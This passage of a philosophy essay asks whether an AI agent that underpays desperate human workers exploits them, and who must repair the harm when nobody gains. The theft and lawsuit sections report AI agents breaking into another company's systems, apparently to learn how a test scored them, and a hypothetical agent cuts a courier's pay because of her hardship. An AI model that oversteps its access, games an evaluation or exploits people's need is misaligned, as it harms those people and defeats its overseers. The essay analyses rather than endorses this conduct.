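On the objective reading, the agent must have a welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this may not require consciousness. Many philosophers count knowledge, achievement or the satisfaction of desires as good for someone even when they don't affect that person's experience. A language agent may be able to have some of these goods, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that anything that can have a welfare good has a welfare.

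To test whether a being must be conscious for its achievements to be good for it, they imagine one that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. They then give it a single, unchanging experience of a white field, or of mild pleasure. If its achievements were not good for it before, it is hard to see why adding this experience would make them so.

Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that the added pleasure has no connection with anything the being does. If a future AI system felt satisfaction when it achieved what it wanted, we would readily agree that the achievement made it better off. Veit thinks only a being capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience can have welfare. Plants and bacteria can be more or less healthy, and health is plausibly a welfare good, but there is no subject whose life goes better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree that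 plants have no wellbeing, even though growing is in some sense good for them. They therefore need to explain why an AI agent's achievements are a different kind of good from a plant's growth. Their best answer is that the agent has beliefs and desires, but Veit denies that these are enough.

In *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?*, Fanciullo (2025) makes the more limited claim that the leading versions of the main theories of welfare do not imply that current AI systems have welfare. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, ask instead whether a system treats its memories, beliefs and commitments as its own and lets them guide what it does. They think such a system may have interests and should be a candidate for moral consideration while its consciousness remains uncertain. An agent can pursue a goal intelligently without a stable history of doing this.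 Yoshizawa and Kanai also accept that Veit's requirement is a serious rival to their view.

If exploitation requires an objective benefit, then whether a worker has been exploited may depend on whether the AI agent they work for has a welfare. Suppose two couriers do identical work for identical pay, one for an agent that has a welfare and the other for an agent that doesn't, and nobody can tell which is which. It would be strange if only one of them had been exploited.

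A defender of the objective reading could answer that moral charges often depend on hidden facts. Whether a driver murdered a pedestrian, for example, depends on what he intended. But the driver's intention is part of how he treated the pedestrian, whereas whether an employer benefits from the money after the work is finished is not part of how the employer treated the courier.

The objective reading also has an awkward consequence for fair pay. An equal split of the surplus gives the agent four dollars an hour, but if the agent has no welfare, so that nothing can be good or bad for it, fairness may not entitle it to any share. The worker should then get the full ten dollars, and is seven dollars short. An agent with a welfare might have a claim to half the surplus, which would leave her only three dollars short. On the objective reading, she would therefore be exploited by the agent that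 underpays her by three dollars but not by the one that underpays her by seven.

One could reply that shares depend on property rather than welfare, so whoever supplies the money deserves a return. But this assumes that an ownerless program can be entitled to money, which is also doubtful. The argument is about what would be fair; in practice, an agent that had to pay ten dollars for work worth ten dollars to it would have no reason to hire anyone.

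The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reading of the condition between the subjective and the objective ones, on which the exploiter must gain resources. The agent in version B gains resources, because underpaying workers leaves it with more money for its goal. Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, calls exploitation "a dividend of servitude", meaning a benefit that the powerful extract by turning vulnerable people into their servants. The workers' servitude produces a dividend for the agent, which can use the money to hire more people on the same terms. But Vrousalis also describes exploitation as domination for *self-enrichment*, and an agent without a welfare may have more money without having a self to enrich.

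### Taking advantage without being able to benefit

These disputes would matter less if anything that could take advantage of a person could also benefit from doing so. On the subjective reading, this is almost true by definition, because every agent has aims that its actions can serve. But if every agent can benefit simply by achieving its aims, requiring a benefit does little to distinguish exploiters from other agents.

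On the objective reading, there are counterexamples that involve no AI. Suppose a rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation whose only purpose is to keep his statue polished. The foundation has no shareholders, its trustees are unpaid and find the task a nuisance, and nobody visits the statue. The foundation pays its polishers three dollars an hour because the town has no other jobs. It takes advantage of them, but it is hard to believe that the foundation has a welfare of its own, and its founder is dead. The trustees gain nothing either, so calling them the real exploiters would not supply a beneficiary.

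Programs may be another counterexample. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk on agency and moral standing, uses DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a system that intuitively doesn't "really care" about anything. AlphaGo can take advantage of an opponent's weak move, but only in the morally neutral sense.

A program might exploit workers' need to impose unfair terms on them without having any concept of need. Suppose it has to hire ten workers. Forty people apply at six dollars an hour and twelve at three dollars, so it offers three. A human employer who looked only at these figures would be taking advantage of whatever made people accept such low pay, at least if he should have known what it was. It is less clear whether we can expect a simple program to know this. An agent built on a language model is a clearer case. It can read a courier's message saying she will lose her flat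 without the job, and lower its offer because of what she wrote.

Other beings can benefit without being able to take advantage of anyone. A newborn whose parents underpay a nurse benefits from the nurse's work but doesn't exploit her. Veit imagines scientists who copy a human atom by atom and keep the copy frozen, never waking it. He thinks the copy would be a welfare subject, although it never does anything. So being able to benefit is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to take advantage of someone. This makes it hard to treat a capacity for welfare as part of what it is to be an exploiter.

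### Exploited by no one in particular

A different answer describes only the workers' position, so it doesn't require deciding whether the software is an agent or has a welfare. The definition that suited the ownerless machines takes this approach. The workers in version B could meet it, since they neither receive nor control the surplus from their work and have no fair alternative. Measures that compare hours of labour given and received take the same approach, and could also count these workers as exploited.

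This answer may be true of version B, but it leaves out the agent's part. The agent chose to pay three dollars when it could have paid six. If it raised the wage, most of the workers' complaint about pay would disappear, even if the property laws, the labour market and the marketplace's rules stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing this answer's sense of "exploitation" with the ordinary one, in which one party exploits another, though both may apply in version B.

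This answer may not fit version D, even though D has no exploiter. Fees and duplicated orders use up the surplus. The workers' labour produces less than it could have, and there may be no benefits left that fail to return to them.

Suppose two shops use programs that respond to each other's prices, and over some months both prices rise by two dollars without any agreement. If the shops keep the two dollars, they gain at their customers' expense. But if running the programs costs the shops exactly two dollars per sale, the customers pay just as much and the shops are no better off. The customers have good reason to object to this arrangement, but it is closer to an expensive mistake than to exploitation.

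### Theft, abuse, oppression and waste

People who think exploitation requires a beneficiary can accept that the agent in version B wrongs its workers but say we should call the wrong something else. Several other names are available, but each describes a different complaint.

Theft does not require the thief to gain, and England's Theft Act 1968 applies whether or not the thief acts for profit. AI agents have already taken things that no human asked them to take. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how a test was scoring them. But the workers in the test case agree to three dollars an hour and receive it. Withholding their wages would be much closer to theft. If paying an unfair wage counts as stealing the rest of a fair one, then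 any human employer who underpays people is also stealing. Exploitation would then be a kind of theft, and we would have no reason to use a different word only when the employer is software.

Abuse doesn't fit well either. The agent might always be polite to its workers and never send them anywhere dangerous. The medical students complain about how their seniors treat them, and better manners would resolve that complaint. The worker's pay would stay the same however politely the agent behaved.

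The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes oppression as depriving people of freedoms or opportunities to which they are entitled. The workers may have been oppressed in this sense before the agent arrived, for example if somebody drove them off their land or kept them out of better jobs. The agent then gave them an extra option, on unfair terms. It may also dominate them once they depend on it, but that is a separate complaint from the low pay.

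The workers object that the agent got its money by underpaying them, and they could make the same objection if it spent the money on a good goal. Spending the money on a goal that arose from garbled instructions also seems wasteful, but anybody can regret that, including people the agent didn't underpay.

These differences let us remove the other wrongs one at a time. Imagine that the agent pays promptly, is always courteous, cannot dismiss anyone without a hearing, and pursues a goal worth pursuing for its own sake. It had no part in making the workers poor. It pays them three dollars an hour for work worth ten because it has worked out that they cannot afford to refuse. This case involves no theft, abuse, oppression or waste, but the workers still have a serious complaint, and we would call it exploitation if a human employer did the same.

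One could still reserve "exploitation" for cases where the employer ends up better off, and call the rest something else, such as "unfair extraction". This would do little harm as long as everyone agreed about the workers' complaint. But the new term would also have to cover the human employer who burns his takings, and perhaps the owner of the worthless goods. It would separate these employers from others who treat their workers exactly the same way, and the distinction makes no difference to the workers.

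### Verdicts on the four versions

The table shows whether the AI agent in each version exploits its workers, depending on what exploitation requires of the exploiter. Every column assumes that the terms are unfair and that the agent gets them by using the workers' need.

| Version | The exploiter must be better off | The exploiter must get closer to a goal | The exploiter must obtain labour |
|---|---|---|---|
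| A: an owner collects the money | no, unless the owner's gain counts | yes, if the work helps | yes |
| B: the agent keeps the money | no | yes, if the work helps | yes |
| C: the agent also has a welfare | yes | yes, if the work helps | yes |
| D: no single agent | no | no | no |

The last column gives the most plausible verdicts, because it treats alike all the employers who do the same thing to their workers.

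In version A, the agent exploits the workers and the owner benefits. An owner who knows nothing about the hiring is not an exploiter, but one who finds out, could stop it, and keeps collecting the money is at least complicit. If the owner told the agent to hire people as cheaply as possible, the agent might merely be the owner's means of exploiting them, like the stand-ins Wertheimer described.

In version B, the agent exploits the workers even though neither it nor any human benefits. It uses their need to get their labour on unfair terms when it could have offered more. This verdict is less secure than the one on version A, because many philosophers accept a benefit condition that rules it out. It also depends on what the software can do. A program that only paid a rate somebody typed in years ago would not be taking advantage of anyone. The workers might still be exploited in the sense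 that requires no exploiter, but the program would just be part of their circumstances.

Version C is exploitation for the same reason as version B, and it also meets the requirement, which some people hold, that an exploiter must be better off. The agent's welfare may give it a claim to some of the surplus, but hardly to seven of the eight dollars. Even a human employer who badly needed money would not be entitled to that much.

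Version D is not exploitation in the ordinary sense. One system posts the jobs, another sets the prices and a third ranks the workers, so no system both sets the unfair terms and obtains the labour. If one of them did both, and lowered its offers because people were desperate, that part of the arrangement would be a case of version B. Even without such a system, the workers may suffer a structural injustice if other people have much better options. They may be as poor as the workers in version B, where the agent still has the money for a fair wage, but in version D that money has been spent on fees and duplicated orders.

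## Responsibility and repair when no one has gained

When someone profits from a wrong, the profit can help to put it right. A court can order the beneficiary to hand it over, or a government can tax it to compensate the people who lost. Even if the beneficiary did nothing wrong, the advantage is a reason to ask more of them than of others. But if an employer has burned his takings, or if fees and duplicated orders have used up the surplus, as in version D of the test case, there is nothing to hand over or tax. The workers need a remedy just as much, and it has to come from somewhere else.

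### Losses without gains

In *Exploitation and Remedial Duties*, Malmqvist and Szigeti explain why it is hard to say what a victim of exploitation has lost. A thief who returns a bicycle puts its owner back where she was before the theft. An employer who rejected the best candidate because she is a woman should put her where she would have been without the discrimination. Neither method works for exploitation, because its victims are often better off than they would be with no deal. Malmqvist and Szigeti therefore compare the deal with a fair one. In an example they take from Valdman, a hiker with a snakebite pays $10,000 for an antidote that normally costs $10. If $10 was the fair price, the seller owes him $9,990.

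By the same method, someone who has worked 100 hours for the AI agent at three dollars an hour instead of six has lost $300. She has lost it whether or not anybody kept it, so she has the same claim after the agent has spent everything, although it is harder to say who should pay.

Malmqvist and Szigeti leave open whether merely benefiting from a wrong creates a duty to repair it. They rely instead on four grounds proposed by the philosopher David Miller. Someone may have a special duty to remedy a bad situation because they are morally responsible for it, because they innocently helped to cause it, because they have a special tie to the victims, or because they are especially able to help. None of these grounds requires that the person gained from the wrong. If the agent's account is empty, a developer who carelessly released the agent could owe the worker money because the developer is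 morally responsible. A company that processed the agent's payments could owe her money because it innocently contributed, and her government could because it has a special tie to her and is especially able to help. Malmqvist and Szigeti give most weight to moral responsibility, partly because the other grounds often apply to too many people at once.

Compensation is easier to fund when someone has gained. In *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, Wong (2025) cites an estimate that trade with China raised American consumers' purchasing power by $411,464 for every job it displaced. Average pay in the affected industries was about $40,000 a year, so consumers could have given each displaced worker ten years' pay and still kept part of the gain. Wong points out that the people who lost their jobs were unlikely to be the ones who gained most.

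In version D nobody has such a surplus, so any compensation must come from people who are no better off for what happened. According to Malmqvist and Szigeti, Miller argues that these people should pay because we all have a strong interest in getting help if we end up in a bad situation. People pay into flood insurance for the same reason, although nobody profits from a flood. This supports a public fund for the workers, but their claim on it would be for help rather than for the return of something that somebody took.

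### Repairing the relationship

Malmqvist and Szigeti argue that giving back the money is necessary but never fully repairs exploitation. Suppose the seller of the antidote regrets what he did and sends the hiker $9,990. The hiker has now paid a fair price, but the seller still used his need to dictate terms to him. Malmqvist and Szigeti call this a relational harm, because it leaves the victim with too low a standing in the relationship. To repair it, the exploiter should apologise and, if the relationship continues, give the victim a say in renegotiating its terms. The apology has to come from the seller himself, even if someone else reimburses the hiker.

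They admit that the hiker is a borderline case, since strangers may have no relationship beyond the sale. The argument is stronger for a worker who has to deal with the same employer every day.

Although Malmqvist and Szigeti assume that exploiters gain, their argument doesn't depend on the exploiter keeping the gain. A seller who lost the $10,000 on the way home would owe the hiker the same apology. The lack of a human exploiter is a bigger obstacle to repair. An AI agent could write an apology, but the workers might reasonably think it worthless if they doubted the agent could feel regret. The agent could still negotiate a wage with them and let them appeal against dismissal, and a court could impose these terms if the agent refused.

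If the agent has been switched off, nobody can repair that relationship. Malmqvist and Szigeti discuss a similar case, in which a clothing manufacturer goes out of business and its manager disappears. A retail company that exploited the workers together with the manufacturer should still compensate them and apologise, though the repair will be incomplete. A developer that was merely careless did not exploit anyone together with the agent, so it could apologise only for its carelessness.

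Unlike repayment alone, better terms also help to prevent a repeat. Appointing a human supervisor is one way to control the agent, but Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists demanding conditions for this. The supervisor must understand how the system reaches its decisions, be able to weigh the moral and legal issues each one raises, and have enough time to do so. Someone who approves hundreds of dismissals an hour would not meet these conditions.

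| Situation | Returning the gain | Making up the workers' loss | Preventing a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an owner has the money | The owner can return it. | The owner can pay from the gain. | The owner can change how the agent treats workers. |
| B: the agent has the money | A court can seize it. | The account can cover it. | A court or supervisor can limit the agent's power. |
| B: the agent has spent the money | Nothing is left to return. | A careless developer or a public fund can pay. | A court or supervisor can limit the agent's power. |
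| D: no single agent | Nobody has a gain to return. | A public fund can pay, though it is less clear how much. | Lawmakers and marketplaces can change the rules. |

### Liability and social connection

Young thought that people look for a culprit too quickly when an injustice is structural. Under what she called the liability model, we find the person or organisation whose voluntary actions caused a harm, check that they knew enough about what they were doing, and hold them responsible. This works for a factory manager who hires thugs to beat union organisers, but less well for low wages in the clothing industry. In an example Young borrowed, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which organised factories and people sewing at home. A factory owner near the bottom of such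 a chain can say, often truthfully, that the firms above leave no money for better pay.

Young proposed a second model, based on social connection. Everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing those processes. It differs from liability in five ways:

- Holding one person responsible does not excuse the others.
- Normal practices come into question, as well as departures from them.
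- The main aim is to change what happens next, because the injustice is still going on. Young expected two new sweatshops to open for each one that closed.
- Each person is partly responsible for the outcome, although nobody can measure their separate contribution.
- People can meet the responsibility only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott won't change a factory.

Young (2004), in *Responsibility & Global Labor Justice*, writes that this kind of responsibility "seeks not to reckon debts, but aims rather to bring about results", so it doesn't need a beneficiary. A subcontractor close to insolvency shares the responsibility because of what it does, even if it earns almost nothing. The same is true in version D of the people who run the separate systems and the marketplaces they use.

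An obvious objection to Young's view is that it makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replied that nobody has to right every wrong alone, and that feeling overwhelmed by injustice is not a reason to pretend there is less of it. But people still need some way to decide what to do.

### Young's four guides

The Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), a summary of a talk by Young, lists four guides to what each person should do. *Power* means being able to influence the process, as a large retailer can. *Privilege* means having an advantaged position in the structure. *Interest* means having something at stake, which is why Young asked victims to take part too. *Collective ability* means belonging to a group that can organise people, such as a union or a student association.

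In this account, privilege matters because privileged people can often make a difference, even if they are not powerful and have not profited from the injustice. Removing the gain therefore doesn't remove the privilege. In version D, nobody receives the seven dollars, but a person with a secure, well-paid job still has more time and money to spend on reform than somebody holding a sign for three dollars an hour.

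Privilege is also absent when nobody is better placed than anyone else, as among the ten potters who compete by opening earlier and earlier. People can still use the other three guides to decide what to do. The town council has the power to set opening hours. All ten potters have an interest in more sleep, and they have some collective ability because they see one another at the market every morning. Without a council, they could still call a meeting.

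The potters' reform costs nothing, however. Suppose version D made everyone equally worse off, and replacing the wasteful systems required a new public job board. Young's other guides would identify people who could organise this, but not people who could easily afford it. Since everyone would be a victim, the work of reform would fall on victims. In the clothing industry, Young could answer that workers know the most about their conditions and that better-off people elsewhere should support them, but here nobody would be better off.

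When no one has gained, compensation is harder because the lost money is gone, but prevention can be easier. Ending pure waste can pay for itself. Once the duplicated orders stop, up to seven dollars an hour becomes available for wages and the job board. Nobody has to give up a profit, so reformers should meet less resistance than they would from a retailer whose prices depend on low pay.

### Insiders and bystanders

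In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) argues that Young's model does not adequately account for power among the people fighting an injustice. Helpers can reproduce domination in the name of justice. For instance, a rich charity might free workers from a bad employer and then decide everything for them.

Gädeke separates people inside a structure of domination from bystanders. The insiders are the dominators, the people they dominate, and the peripheral agents who help sustain the structure. They share political responsibility because their positions help keep the structure going, and they should acknowledge and undermine those positions instead of simply using them. Bystanders have only a limited responsibility to support the struggle against domination. Political responsibility is also separate from moral responsibility for one's own behavior. A husband may treat his wife well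 and still have a duty to oppose the laws that give him power over her.

These distinctions concern people's positions, so they apply whether or not anyone gains. In version B, the peripheral agents might include the marketplace and officials who ignore the workers' complaints, while a person with no connection to any of them would be a bystander. The agent itself is the difficult case. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers deny that AI systems can bear responsibility, on the grounds that such systems lack freedom, higher-level intentions and the ability to act for reasons. Even if an agent responds to reasons well enough to dominate people, it seems unlikely to accept a duty to dismantle its own power, so the human insiders would have to dismantle it.

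Buddeberg combines Young's model with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's view that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. This idea is useful for version D, where each company may check its own program but nobody has the job of studying the programs' joint effect. Discussion doesn't provide anyone with an income, though, and Buddeberg expects many people to follow their own interests. She answers that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

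Her own examples have clear beneficiaries. The people who label data for AI systems often work long hours for very low pay, which she says benefits technology companies and their users. She also reads Young as making everyone who benefits from an unjust order responsible for it, but Young's 2005 article bases responsibility on contributing to the process. The two readings could differ about an owner in version A who collects the money but does nothing to maintain the arrangement. They agree about the people who run the systems in version D, since those people contribute without gaining.

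### California's suit against OpenAI

A claim of liability doesn't always require a gain either. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in by its agents. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). If Bonta is right, OpenAI is at fault even if it gained nothing from the break-in.

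The remedies depend more on gain. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta considers OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law because its conduct could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If there were no such profits, the second order would have no effect, but the first would still make sense.

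OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. If every lab has the problem, that is a good reason for rules that bind them all. It is a weaker defence against carelessness, because a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee. The later improvements may reduce the danger, but they don't show that the earlier precautions were adequate. The court will have to decide whether they were.

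### Whether the makers escape blame

Critics worry that if everybody shares responsibility, the people who built a harmful system can escape blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises a similar objection about the Iraq war. It credits Young's model with directing Americans towards abolishing the "war machine" behind unjust wars, but argues that the model plays down their culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the war.

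Young replies that shared responsibility "adds to rather than replaces" liability. She did want less blame in campaigns for reform, because people who feel accused look for somebody else to accuse, and in a structural injustice they can easily find someone. This advice is sensible for persuading shoppers but poor for dealing with a company that knew of a danger and could have prevented it. Young's model doesn't require us to treat the two alike.

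Responsibility can also change as people learn more. In Browne and McKeown's collection, Jude Browne argues that a structural injustice with no traceable culprit may become one that involves fault. Perhaps the first developer whose agent began hiring people for a goal nobody chose could not have foreseen it. Once the case was public, a second developer who left out the same safeguard would not have that excuse. People who work together to investigate and publicise harms can therefore give courts the evidence they need to hold particular companies liable.

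This takes time. Wolff warns in the same collection against overlooking individual victims while pursuing large reforms. A worker who is $300 short may need the money this month. A public fund could pay her and later recover the cost from any developer a court found at fault, much as some countries compensate people injured by uninsured drivers.
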